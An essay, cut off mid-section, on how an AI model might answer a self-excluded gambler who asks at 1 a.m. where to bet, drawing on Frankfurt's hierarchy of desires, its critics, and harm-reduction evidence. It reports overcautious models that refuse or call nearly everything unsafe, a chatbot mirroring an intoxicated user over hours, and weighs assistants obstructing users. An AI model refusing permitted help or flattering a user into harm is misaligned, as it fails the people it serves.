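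The mildest option is for the assistant to remind the user of the January exclusion, then name a site if they still want one. Even a defender of compliance could accept this, and it works well for a user who has forgotten the exclusion or changed their mind. But it isn't enough for the user who has already said they hate what they are doing. That user remembers the exclusion, and by naming a casino the assistant would still serve a desire they disown.

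When the assistant declines, it stops contributing to the bet and leaves the user free to look elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test that favors this choice. A system's behavior passes if it is at least as good as doing nothing, by the standards of every preference state the person could be in. Naming a casino fails by the standards of the user who wants to stop, and blocking the bet fails by those of the user who craves it. Declining leaves the user roughly where they would have been without an assistant, so it passes, apart from the annoyance of the refusal. Doing nothing always passes, so the test is easy to meet, but passing it shows that declining imposes very little on anyone.

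The assistant should also be honest about its reason. If it pretended not to know of any sites, it would deceive the user in a way they never endorsed, and the user would have no chance to reply that they had reconsidered.

The argument doesn't by itself justify obstructing the user, such as by blocking gambling sites on their phone, delaying a bank transfer or messaging their partner. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. If someone locks him in a room, he doesn't take the drug, but he still doesn't have the will he wants. A person who wants to stop gambling may also strongly object to some ways of being stopped, such as a message to their partner.

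The argument still needs the premise that the user consented to the particular measure. GAMSTOP can legitimately obstruct people because they sign up for it and choose the minimum period. Alice, likewise, explicitly asked her assistant to refuse. The user in the running example asked gambling companies to refuse their bets, but only told the assistant about that request. The request is good evidence of what they endorse, but it doesn't authorize the assistant to block anything. If they had asked the assistant in January to block gambling sites until July, the case for doing so would be much stronger.

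Even then, obstruction makes mistakes more harmful. Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike a person, can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, assuming that the user can't switch it off. This makes it useful to someone who expects to weaken. But if the user really changed their mind in February, an assistant that wrongly declines makes them spend a few minutes searching, while one that they can't switch off could stop them until July from acting on a desire they now endorse.

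## The case that neither level of desire has automatic authority

An assistant that declines to name a casino because the user disowns the craving to gamble assumes that the user's attitude towards the craving represents the user in a way that the craving doesn't. Philosophers began to attack this assumption within a few years of Frankfurt's 1971 essay. If they are right, an assistant may still decline, but it needs a better reason than the level of the desire.

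### The regress

The oldest objection applies Frankfurt's test to the second-order desire itself. It has three premises:

1. A desire has authority, so that acting on it counts as governing oneself, only if the person endorses it with a higher-order desire.
2. A higher-order desire can give authority to another desire only if it has authority itself.
3. Nobody has an endless series of higher-order desires.

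It follows that no desire has authority. Hardly anyone accepts this, so a defender of Frankfurt has to reject a premise. The second is the obvious choice, but rejecting it raises the ab initio problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes. If the highest desire needs no endorsement, self-government ultimately depends on something the person doesn't govern.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that second-order volitions are themselves only desires, so bringing them into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Someone could even be a wanton about them, with no preference about which one prevails. Suppose a user at 1 a.m. wants to bet, wants not to be moved by that desire, and also wishes that this disapproval had less of a hold on them. If the assistant should always serve the highest-order desire, it should help with the bet. But a fourth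 desire could reverse the answer, and it is hard to believe that the right reply depends on how many further desires the user forms.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, saying that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thinks this answer is either arbitrary or an admission that what matters is commitment rather than the order of desires. People can commit themselves to not gambling, for example, without thinking about their desires.

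Frankfurt revised his answer several times. In a 1987 essay, as Christman reports in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of work on autonomy, he called an endorsement decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change their mind. He compared this to checking a sum, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. Someone who has added up the figures several times can reasonably stop, because they expect to get the same total again. This answers the charge of arbitrariness. A user who spent December going through their bank statements and then decided to quit has stopped deliberating for a similar reason. The notes also raise the question of whether identification requires so much confidence. It probably doesn't, since people can be committed to quitting and still suspect that a good argument might someday change their mind.

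In the 1987 essay, Frankfurt also explains why commitment should matter. A person who makes up their mind overcomes an inner division and becomes more unified, a condition he calls wholeheartedness. But plenty of people remain divided about which desires they want to act on, and *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. For example, a user might think gambling is stupid, but their Saturday bets are the last thing they still do with their father. Being torn seems a fair response, and an assistant that looks for a wholehearted commitment won't find one.

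Frankfurt's later answer appeals to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. In the more technical definition in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), a person is satisfied with a higher-order desire if they have no still-higher-order aversion to it. This is the neatest of Frankfurt's repairs because it stops the regress. Satisfaction is the absence of an attitude, so there is no further attitude to endorse.

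But resistance can disappear for bad reasons. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, allows that people can make a desire their own "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. The philosopher Greenspan, a former smoker, describes a smoker who, after several failed attempts to write a paper without cigarettes, decides in advance that they simply need to smoke while writing. This ends the conflict, but perhaps only because the smoker has stopped thinking about the harm. A gambler who is tired of failing to quit could reach satisfaction in the same way. *Identification and Autonomy*, a dissertation on Frankfurt's philosophy, objects more generally that his notion of identification becomes too broad to separate a person's own desires from the rest.

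None of these revisions requires that a person came to the commitment in an acceptable way. Christman imagines a hypnotist who implants a desire along with an instruction to keep identifying with it, even after learning about the hypnosis. The victim's endorsement could be as decisive as anyone's. Frankfurt accepts that history is irrelevant here and holds that what counts is "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves".

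By 2005 he had also taken a harder line on disowned desires. He argues that a desire by itself gives a person no reason to satisfy it. "What it gives him is a problem", which is whether to identify with the desire or reject it. He imagines a father who suddenly has an inexplicable desire to kill the son he loves. The father has no reason to do it, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. A desire that someone has rejected in this way may still be irresistible, but it has no legitimate authority. If the craving to gamble is like the father's impulse, the assistant should give it no weight. But unlike the father, most gamblers can say something in favor of acting on their desire, if only that the bet would be exciting.

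### Values instead of higher desires

Watson gives similar examples, including a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. For Watson, this desire lacks authority because the player sees nothing good in injuring his opponent. Watson doesn't need to appeal to a second-order desire to explain this.

Watson therefore replaces the two levels with two systems. A person's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, lead them to judge what is best to do, all things considered. Their motivational system consists of whatever moves them to act. The two mostly overlap, but where they differ, a person may intentionally do something they don't think worth doing. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making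 up a good and defensible life.

On this account, the user's basic judgment is about gambling, and any desire about their desires follows from it. If the user thinks gambling isn't worthwhile, they will naturally want not to be moved by the desire to gamble. This answers the regress fairly well, because the judgment doesn't depend on a series of ever-higher desires. People can still question any one of their values, but only by relying on their other values. Watson says that someone who rejected all their values at once would have no standpoint from which to judge anything.

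Watson also concedes that an unsatisfied desire can be painful and distracting, which gives a person some reason to get rid of it. But they can do that either by satisfying the desire or by other means, and Watson suggests tranquilizers or cold showers. The user's craving may therefore give them a reason to seek relief without giving them any reason to prefer betting to other ways of getting it.

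An assistant that tried to apply the theory would have trouble identifying the user's values. Watson points out that a desire can temporarily color a person's judgment, so that they think its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. At 1 a.m. the user might sincerely say that a bet would be good for them, then think it absurd the next morning. Watson also warns that some attitudes can be mistaken for values. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage they see no reason to continue. A gambler's guilt could likewise come from their upbringing rather than their own judgment.

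A deeper doubt is whether judgments of value represent a person any better than desires do. In a reply quoted in the Notes to Personal Autonomy, Frankfurt imagines concluding that he shouldn't seek his children's well-being. He suspects that he would go on loving them anyway, and he denies that this would make the love alien to him. If he is right, people can identify with something that their considered judgment rejects. Watson's theory has difficulty explaining this, although it explains the squash player well.

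### Attitudes that come from other people

Even if the regress stops somewhere, it doesn't follow that a person's highest attitudes are the ones most truly theirs. The philosopher Irving Thalberg raised this problem in *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978). A hierarchy of desires shows only which attitudes are about which others, and an attitude doesn't become more a person's own by being about another attitude. Someone who thinks the higher level is the real self therefore needs an argument beyond the hierarchy itself.

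Thalberg begins his paper by asking how desires that result from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or narcotics addiction differ from harmless ones. Higher-order desires can have these origins too. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a theory much like Frankfurt's, tried to exclude such cases by requiring that nobody has subverted the person's ability to reflect. According to Christman, Thalberg replied that this only restarts the regress, because the act of identifying with a desire must now be autonomous, which requires another autonomous act of identification, and so on.

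The feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman argued in 1986 that a person's higher-order desires may sometimes be less authentic than their lower-order ones. People acquire many of their principles through upbringing and social pressure, which can shape what they think they ought to want more thoroughly than it shapes their impulses. If so, an attitude's higher place in the hierarchy is poor evidence that it is the person's own. In Christman's summary of her example, a woman hates doing the dishes but makes herself do them because she has learned that this is her role. At the higher level she approves of doing the work, but her reluctance seems to reveal more about her.

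The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses a related problem for wholeheartedness, Thomas Hill's "Deferential Wife", who counts her own interests as less important than her husband's and isn't at all ambivalent about it. By Frankfurt's standard she is autonomous. Many feminists resist that conclusion because women are expected to be servile and may come to endorse the role for that reason.

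Christman judges whether a desire is authentic by its history. Roughly, it is authentic if the person paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. This test rules out desires implanted by a hypnotist, since the victim would presumably object on learning what had happened, unless the hypnosis prevented that too. It works less well for norms a person absorbed early and deeply. Paul Benson's example is a successful student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has learned to measure her worth by it. Benson doubts that she would have resisted even if she had noticed what she was learning.

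Friedman's argument applies to some people who exclude themselves from gambling. One user may have joined a self-exclusion scheme because a parent taught them that all betting is sinful, although they enjoy a small bet and can afford it. But social pressure also affects first-order desires. Someone may want to bet because their friends do, or because they have seen many advertisements for betting apps. Friedman's argument therefore removes the presumption in favor of the higher-order desire without creating one in favor of the craving. She proposed that people are autonomous when their desires of different orders fit together, with neither level having automatic authority.

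In her later account, Friedman is more tolerant of socialized preferences than the dishes example might suggest. She accepts that a woman who stays in an abusive marriage for religious reasons can be autonomous if those reasons reflect what the woman really cares about, though less autonomous than someone who rejects such norms. On this view, a user who gives up gambling because of their religion could clearly be acting autonomously.

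### Plans that last from January to March

The theories so far mostly concern a person's attitudes at one moment, but the user wants different things in January and March. Michael Bratman's account in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) is more helpful. He emphasizes that people form plans and policies to organize what they do over time, and think of themselves as agents who begin, develop and complete long projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains why plans might bear on authority. They help make a person more than a sequence of mental states, so it is reasonable to think that whether a motive has the person's support depends partly on whether it fits their plans.

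If that's right, the January exclusion matters because the user made it as a plan for the following months, knowing that some nights would be difficult. The user doesn't need to have been calmer or wiser in January, and the exclusion doesn't need to express a desire of any particular order. This improves on an appeal to levels, and it also explains why a passing wish to be less strict, which the user hasn't organized anything around, shouldn't cancel the exclusion even though the wish is higher in the hierarchy.

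But people also revise their plans, and sometimes they should. The Notes to Personal Autonomy mention Richard Holton's point that weakness of will, in one familiar sense, is a failure to follow through on an earlier resolution. Someone who reconsiders for good reasons and drops the resolution isn't weak. The assistant would need to know whether the user changed the plan or failed to keep it, and the user may not be sure at the time. A plan may also be unwise, or not even the user's own idea. A person can keep to a policy for years because a domineering partner insisted on it and they never questioned it.

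Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. He successfully managed his future behavior, but it's odd to say he governed himself while struggling against the ropes. Similarly, an assistant that carried out the user's January plan might help them avoid betting without helping them govern themselves at 1 a.m.

### Huckleberry Finn and the whole person

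In Mark Twain's 1884 novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck's upbringing has taught him that helping Jim is wrong. Faraci and Shoemaker recount in *Huck vs. Jojo* that Huck believes he will go to hell for failing to turn Jim in.

Huck judges that he shouldn't help Jim, but his sympathy overrides that judgment, much as the craving overrides the unwilling addict's wish to refrain. Most readers admire Huck, and they don't think of his sympathy as an outside force that happened to have good results. If a person's considered judgment always represented them best, Huck would have betrayed himself by helping Jim. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment akrasia. Huck's case is inverse akrasia, because his judgment was mistaken and his action was right.

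In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) use cases like Huckleberry Finn's to reject the idea that one part of the mind, such as reason or higher-order desire, is the real person. They argue that the praise or blame someone deserves for an action depends on how well the motives behind it are integrated with the rest of their personality. A motive is better integrated the deeper it is and the less it conflicts with the person's other deep beliefs and desires. Huck's concern for Jim can therefore belong to him more fully than the principle he has learned and still endorses, that helping a slave escape is wrong.

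Two gamblers with equally strong cravings might differ in how well their desire to bet is integrated with the rest of their lives. One has loved horse racing since childhood, chooses holidays near racecourses and has most of their friends at the track, but feels vaguely guilty about the money. The other bets alone on their phone, has no interest in any sport, and keeps losing money saved for their children. Both might say they disapprove of their betting, but that disapproval could matter much more in the second case because the desire is not well integrated.

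Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, particularly its final part, doesn't support the lesson Arpaly draws from Huck. Even if that is right, a philosopher can invent a boy who does fit Arpaly's description. A more serious worry is that we may identify Huck's sympathy with his true self because we agree with it. According to an Oxford University Press blog post (2015) about a study by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and Paul Bloom, people's prior moral views seem to determine which attitudes they assign to someone's true self. Someone who disapproves of gambling may therefore see the January user as more real than the March one, while someone who dislikes puritanism may see the reverse.

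Long habits also raise a problem for integration. After twenty years, a gambler may have arranged their friendships, routines and sense of humor around betting. Their desire to bet is then deep and conflicts with very little, so the theory might count it as largely their own, even if it began as a compulsion. Arpaly and Schroeder were also explaining praise and blame. Someone may be responsible for acting on a desire because it is their own, but it doesn't follow that an assistant should help them satisfy it.

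Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, also rejects a privileged part of the self, and argues that people are more autonomous when they decide from a richer and broader perspective. This test is easier to use, because an assistant can't measure how deep a desire is but can ask whether the user has thought about tomorrow's rent. The answer would show how much the user is taking into account, whichever desire they act on.

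### The real self and a system with many users

The table shows how these theories might apply to the request at 1 a.m.

| Theory | What it suggests about the request | What the assistant would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: decisive, wholehearted commitment | Decline if the user rejects the craving without reservation. No clear answer if they are torn | Whether the user has any reservations |
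| Frankfurt: satisfaction | Serve the desire the user is content to be moved by | Whether the user feels any resistance to it |
| Watson: values | Decline if the user doesn't think the bet worth making | What the user would judge in a cool and honest moment |
| Friedman: integration of levels | Neither desire wins because of its level | How the user's principles and impulses fit together, and what shaped them |
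| Bratman: plans and policies | Treat the exclusion as standing until the user revises it | Whether the user has reconsidered or is giving in |
| Arpaly and Schroeder: the whole self | Give more weight to the desire that fits the rest of the user's personality | What the user cares about most deeply, and what conflicts with it |

The last column requires a lot of information about the user. A close friend might know some of it, but an assistant usually has only a few messages and perhaps a record of earlier conversations. It will be tempting to fill the gaps by guessing what the user really wants.

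The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning about guesses of this kind in his criticism of positive liberty, the idea that people are free when they are their own masters. He warned that once we divide a person into a real self that ought to rule and a lower self that ought to obey, someone else can claim to know what the real self wants, then coerce the person and call it liberation. But Berlin didn't dismiss the whole idea. Christman notes that he counted self-government among the values of a free society, and in a passage that Watson quotes, Berlin describes kleptomaniacs and dipsomaniacs as "compulsive choosers".

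The warning applies to the whole-self theory at least as much as to Frankfurt's. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* points out that Arpaly and Schroeder's target is really the view that the self consists of what a person consciously endorses. An observer who adopts their theory can conclude that someone's deepest concerns are the opposite of what that person says, as with Huck. That conclusion is plausible in Huck's case because the author of the novel tells us what he feels. An assistant that reasoned this way could overrule both what the user said in January and what they say in March, based on a personality it had inferred for them. Appeals to a "true self" can do serious harm, as they have in conversion therapy.

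Such mistakes are worse when they affect many users. A friend who misjudges what you really want affects one person, and you probably have other friends who would judge differently. A company that builds a theory of the real self into an assistant applies it to every user, and the designers' moral views may influence the theory without their noticing. Suppose that a million users who once asked for help to stop gambling later ask where to bet, and that 5 percent of them have genuinely changed their minds. A rule that always follows the earlier request would wrongly treat 50,000 people as still wanting to stop.

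But a rule of always following the latest request serves a craving that the other 950,000 still disown, and at this scale it also settles the same conflict the same way for everyone. Berlin's warning therefore doesn't show that an assistant should comply. It also doesn't show that declining is wrong, because declining, unlike obstructing, coerces nobody. The objection would be stronger if every available assistant declined and people had no other practical way to get the information.

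The warning does give an assistant a reason to let users dispute its interpretation of what they want. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) argues that theories based on second-order desires have trouble explaining how people make, contest and settle claims that someone is acting autonomously. It suggests treating autonomy as a practical, normative matter instead of a metaphysical one. An assistant could do this by telling the user what it is relying on: "In January you told me you'd excluded yourself. Has that changed?" The user can confirm the fact, correct it or explain what has changed. They have no comparable way to answer an assistant that tells them their real self doesn't want to bet.

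## The case for reducing harm without ranking the user's desires

A needle exchange worker who hands someone a clean syringe usually doesn't know whether that person hates their addiction, enjoys it or has never thought about it. The syringe lowers the risk of HIV in all three cases. If an assistant could similarly make gambling less dangerous, it could help the user at 1 a.m. without first working out which desires are really theirs.

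### Harm reduction as an ethic

Harm reduction means lowering the damage a behavior does without requiring that it stop. The approach is most developed for drug use, where aidsmap's *Harm reduction* describes services that support people "with no condition of stopping drug use". The National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2021) places safer use, managed use and abstinence on one spectrum, and calls for services that neither judge nor coerce. It says workers should meet people "where they're at", but offers no universal formula for this because people's needs differ. Center for Care Innovations' *Foundations of Harm Reduction* measures success by people's quality of life and well-being, and says workers shouldn't leave people where they found them.

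Harm reductionists rank outcomes by how harmful they are. Injecting with a shared needle is worse than injecting with a clean one, whether or not the person endorses the desire to inject. Harm reductionists also try to keep people in contact with services, since someone who expects a lecture may not come back when they have an infection or want to quit.

Modern harm reduction grew out of needle exchange and opioid substitution. In *An ethical defense of safer supply*, the philosopher Arthur Krieger describes an older British practice of letting doctors prescribe people the drug they were addicted to. He also describes an influential 1980s program in Merseyside that tried to prevent HIV among people who injected heroin. Prescribing heroin was a small part of that program.

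There is fairly good evidence that needle exchange reduces HIV transmission. *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (2014) pooled 12 studies with at least 12,000 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one person followed for a year). The pooled effect size was 0.66, or about a third less transmission, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 1.01, just including 1, which means no effect. In the six better studies the reduction was larger, with an effect size of 0.42 and an interval from 0.22 to 0.81. Other services probably contributed to the reduction.

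Opioid agonist treatment gives people a prescribed opioid, usually methadone or buprenorphine, in place of the one they are addicted to. A 2021 review by Santo and colleagues covered 15 randomized trials with 3,852 people and 36 cohort studies with 749,634, according to the NHS's *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality*. Patients died less than half as often during treatment, with a rate ratio of 0.47, according to The Carlat Report's *Opioid agonist treatment and decreased mortality*. Nearly all the participants were in cohort studies, which don't assign treatment at random, so some of the difference may be because people who stay in treatment have more stable lives. Only a very large difference in stability could explain the whole result, though.

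### Consent to prescribed heroin

Doctors who prescribe heroin go further than needle exchange workers, because they supply the drug itself. Krieger cites a review of the randomized trials up to 2012, in which supervised heroin compared well with methadone and morphine at keeping people in treatment, reducing street drug use and crime, and improving health. But the trials needed participants' consent, and some ethicists doubted that people addicted to heroin could give it.

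Louis Charland, who holds that addiction displaces a person's stable values, argued in 2002 that researchers should drop their usual presumption that an adult can consent. *Problems of Control* explains that he thinks compulsion biases the decision, so someone considering a heroin trial gives too much weight to getting heroin.

Foddy and Savulescu, who defend consent in *Addiction and autonomy*, also deny that the offer is coercive, since anyone who turns it down can carry on as before.

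Krieger thinks both sides misunderstand addiction. Against Charland, he points out that addicted people still care about their health, their freedom and the people close to them. Someone who injects xylazine, a drug that can cause severe wounds, still wants treatment for them. Against Foddy and Savulescu, he argues that addictive cravings differ from ordinary appetites in their intensity, duration and recurrence, and that people's control over them is unusually unreliable.

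He then argues that addiction impairs a person's ability to choose between using and not using, but not their ability to choose between comparable sources of the drug. Suppose someone addicted to heroin has to pick either a small bag of strong heroin or a large bag of weak heroin, with the same total effect. Their addiction won't determine which one they pick. Similarly, it won't force them to prefer a supervised prescription to street heroin.

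Timing is an exception. People with addictions discount delayed rewards especially steeply, so they may choose a small dose now over a much larger one tomorrow. Krieger therefore wants doctors to consider timing when asking for consent, and he agrees with Foddy and Savulescu that doctors should not ask while the person is severely intoxicated or in severe withdrawal.

When the user at 1 a.m. asks where to bet, the request also involves two choices, whether to bet and how. If Krieger is right, a craving makes the request poor evidence that the user wants to bet, all things considered. But the craving gives the assistant much less reason to doubt the user's other preferences, such as wanting to lose £20 rather than £500, so the assistant can take those at face value. If the user refuses to wait until morning, however, the refusal may reflect only the steep discounting.

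The defense of consent also fits the January user better than the March one. Foddy and Savulescu had in mind sober people who approach researchers about a future treatment. Someone typing during a craving is closer to a patient in withdrawal, even if gambling doesn't have the same physical effects.

A later article, also called *Addiction and autonomy*, accepts that many addicted people use drugs willingly but argues that they may still lack full autonomy. If someone relies on a drug to manage their emotions, the values connected with that use can gradually become central to their idea of a good life. On this view, a user's sincere statement that they are happy to gamble doesn't show that their request is fully autonomous, so an assistant has a further reason to consider the likely damage as well as what the user endorses.

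### Whether naming a casino reduces harm

Krieger's discussion of complicity suggests that an assistant naming the least bad casino doesn't reduce harm in the way a doctor does by prescribing clean heroin. He discusses Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino's argument that people can be complicit in a harm by supplying a key ingredient for it, making it more likely, or endorsing it, and that needle exchanges do none of these. Krieger disagrees about the first, because a clean syringe is a key ingredient in an overdose that involves it, even if the person could have found another syringe. He defends prescribed heroin on different grounds: it replaces something much more dangerous, and using it under medical supervision isn't immoral.

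An assistant that named an unlicensed casino would give the user a key thing they need to gamble, without replacing anything more dangerous. This is more like giving someone a dealer's phone number than prescribing heroin. Licensed sites would be the obvious safer supply, but the user's exclusion covers them. So a harm reductionist has a good reason not to name an unlicensed site, even for a willing gambler.

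### Deposit limits and interruptions

Gambling companies offer their own harm reduction tools. Customers can set a deposit limit, which caps how much they can pay into their account in a day, week or month. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* explains that customers can usually lower a limit at once but have to wait before raising it. A limit set in the afternoon can therefore still hold at 1 a.m. The same article cites a survey of 50 popular online operators, 49 of which offered tools such as limits and short breaks from play.

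The evidence for these tools is much weaker than the evidence for needle exchange or methadone. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviews a study of almost 50,000 gamblers, in which heavy gamblers who set a limit reduced their spending more than those who didn't. But only 1.31 percent of gamblers set one, and those who did may have been planning to cut down anyway. When another research team sent messages about limits to customers of Australian betting sites, only 0.71 percent of recipients set a limit, compared with 0.08 percent of customers who received no message. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, noted that such tools were common despite a lack of clear evidence that they kept people from spending more than they had planned.

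Limits that a company imposes apply even to customers who wouldn't choose them, but they can be too high to matter. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 customers of the betting company bwin, which capped everyone's deposits. Only 160 customers, or 0.3 percent, exceeded the cap. They placed more and larger bets than other customers, and their gambling became slightly worse afterwards. The study can't show what they would have done without a cap, but it gives little reason to think that reaching it made them more careful.

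Companies can also interrupt play. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a study of about 70,000 online slot machine players, some of whom saw a pop-up message comparing their play with other people's. More players ended their session after this message than after a simpler one. But the message appeared only after 1,000 spins, and very few sessions lasted that long.

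Unlike most of the customers in these studies, the user at 1 a.m. chose a much stricter measure than a deposit limit when they acted in January. This user may be more willing than most to accept a suggestion about limits, but the low uptake in the studies is a reason not to assume that they will.

### What the assistant would do

An assistant that follows this ethic would start with safety, even if the user hasn't asked about it. It would warn that an unlicensed gambling site might not pay out winnings.

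It also wouldn't look for sign-up bonuses, suggest a bigger bet to recover earlier losses or explain how to get around a bank's gambling block. Each of these could increase the harm, including for someone who is determined to bet.

Next it would offer something less damaging, such as waiting until morning or first putting the rent money somewhere the user can't easily reach. If the user is going to bet anyway, it could ask how much they can afford to lose and encourage them to stop there.

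The assistant would mention a support line plainly and only once. Finally, it would make it easy for the user to come back. By 4 a.m. the same person may have lost £300 and be thinking about borrowing money to win it back. They are more likely to ask for help then if the earlier conversation didn't end in a scolding.

Whether this works better than a plain refusal depends on what the user would otherwise do. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

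| What the assistant does | Chance that the user bets | Average loss if they bet | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and says nothing more | 60% | £500 | £300 |
| Discusses limits, and every user who bets stops at £100 | 90% | £100 | £90 |
| Discusses limits, but only one in ten of those who bet stops at £100 | 90% | £460 | £414 |

The example assumes that talking about limits makes betting seem more acceptable and therefore more likely. The conversation still prevents most of the damage if users keep to the limit, but a plain refusal does better if they mostly ignore it, as the studies of deposit limits suggest they might. Refusal would also do better if it left only a 10 percent chance of a bet, because the expected loss would then be £50.

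The user is less certain to bet than the typical patient in a heroin trial is to inject. Someone who has injected for years despite several treatments will very probably inject again, so a doctor can treat continued use as nearly certain. The user has an exclusion in force and may well go to bed if the assistant doesn't help. An assistant that assumes the bet is inevitable could make it more likely.

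### How well language models give safety information

Many people already ask AI systems about drugs. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) found that one in three Americans aged 18 to 29 reported using generative AI for something related to substances, mainly to find information. Wrong answers may increase harm even when the assistant is meant to reduce it.

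*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,160 questions based on harm reduction sources. Most were yes-or-no questions about whether something was safe, and the rest asked for quantities, such as doses, or for the risk of combining two drugs. The models answered first without the sources, then with relevant passages from them.

The best models answered about 95 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly with the passages, but none reached 90 percent without them. Accuracy on quantities often fell below 60 percent, even when the researchers allowed a margin of error. The models usually overestimated the risks of combining drugs, but they sometimes underestimated them dangerously. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini rated opioids with ketamine as low risk under medical supervision, although the combination can make an unconscious person choke on vomit. The passages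 eliminated such severe underestimates but increased the number of mild ones.

Too much caution also caused errors. OpenBio-70B, a medical model, scored 59 percent because it called almost everything unsafe. Such answers are of little use to someone who will take a drug anyway and wants to know which choice is less dangerous.

Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, asked four models 12 questions about wheel filters, which remove impurities from crushed tablets before injection, and about services in the Australian state of Victoria. They scored the answers out of 60 points for completeness and correctness. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87 percent, ChatGPT-4o 77 percent, a version of DeepSeek R1 22 percent, and Llama 4 18 percent. DeepSeek and Llama refused to explain how to use a filter, and DeepSeek also discouraged people from using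 filters at all, even though filters lower the risk of infection. All four models used warm and supportive language, so a kind tone doesn't reliably indicate a useful answer.

Choo and colleagues collected their answers in July 2025, and both studies used models that are now old. Newer models may have much more knowledge, but that won't help if their developers train them to refuse.

A warning can also make a harmful answer seem safe. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a study of questions related to eating disorders, describes replies that first recommend a specialist and then give dietary advice that is often unsafe. An assistant would do much the same if it gave a helpline number and then named an unlicensed casino.

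Some evidence suggests that developers can improve refusals. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), instructions based on psychological practice raised the quality of one model's refusals by 28.1 percent over a generic baseline, on 500 safety-related requests. Other language models scored the replies, and two people checked the scoring. The scores measure the text of the replies and can't establish whether anyone came to less harm. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports no known studies of language models as dedicated harm reduction tools in addiction care.

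Tests with single questions also miss what happens in long conversations. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* describes how ChatGPT mirrored Sam Nelson's tone over many hours while he was intoxicated or planning to be. An assistant can keep a user in contact with help without becoming their companion in drug use or gambling. One precaution is to limit the information a system can use. TalkingDrugs' *Is there a place for AI in harm reduction?* describes an Australian chatbot, dib, that uses only information from the website of the foundation that runs it.

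### When the user wants to abstain

The main objection to this position is that in January the user wanted to stop gambling, not to gamble more safely. If the assistant helps them plan a £20 bet, it accepts the desire they disown and negotiates only over the amount. The smaller bet is still a relapse, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict would have the same complaint about a clean dose.

Harm reductionists can reply that abstinence is one of the goals they support. If the user writes "help me not do this", the assistant should help them get through the night without betting. It doesn't need a theory about second-order desires, because not betting is also the least damaging outcome.

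They can add that abstinence is an unfair standard when people are unlikely to achieve it. Krieger points out that most addicted people have sincerely tried to quit more than once and failed. With opioids, a failed attempt can be fatal. Potts, summarizing the review by Santo and colleagues, reports that deaths from all causes were six times higher in the four weeks after people stopped opioid agonist treatment. A clinician writing in Psychiatric Times' *Rock and Hard Place* finds it troubling that helping patients stay off opioids raises their risk of death if they relapse, partly because they lose their tolerance. Someone who wants to abstain may therefore still need to know how to survive a relapse.

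This reply is persuasive for opioids but weaker for gambling. A gambler who abstains doesn't lose a protective physical tolerance, and two months of exclusion don't show that abstinence has failed. Krieger defends prescribed heroin only as a last resort, after a diagnosis and a careful comparison of risks, and an assistant talking to a gambler at 1 a.m. has done neither. It should probably first try to help the user avoid the bet, and discuss limits only if the user makes clear they will bet anyway.

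Deciding what counts as harm is also difficult. Suppose the user promised their partner that they would never gamble again. A £5 bet would cost them very little money but could seriously damage the relationship and their confidence that they can stop. A harm reductionist who cares about the user's quality of life has to count that damage, and can only learn about it by asking what the user values. The desire the user endorses then matters as evidence of how much a bet would harm them. That desire still doesn't automatically take priority, because the user may have exaggerated the importance of a single lapse. But an assistant that considered only the stake would underestimate the harm.

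## Does craving show what a person prefers?

If a strong craving to bet is a strong preference for betting, an assistant that names a casino at 1 a.m. at least serves something the user prefers. But according to an influential theory in neuroscience, people can feel strongly drawn to something they don't expect to enjoy and don't think worth having. A craving would then be weak evidence of what someone prefers, except in the economist's sense in which people prefer whatever they choose. Critics reply that addicted people respond to rewards and threats as other people do, so taking a drug is a choice like any other.

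### "Wanting" and liking

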